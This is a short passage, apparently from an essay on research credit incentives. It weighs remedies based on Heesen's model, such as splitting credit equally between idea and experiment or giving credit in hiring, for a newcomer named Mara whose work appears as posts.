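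Another remedy, based on Heesen's model, is to stop giving extra credit to whoever finishes a project. Splitting the credit equally lowers the break-even value only to 0.60, so it wouldn't be enough for a post that gets half credit. It could also be unfair when the experiment is much harder than the idea. Of these remedies, credit in hiring seems the best place to start for newcomers like Mara, because an employer can act alone and check her ability with a work test. A reviewed outlet would be more useful to someone who already has a strong post and needs a university or a visa office to recognise it.
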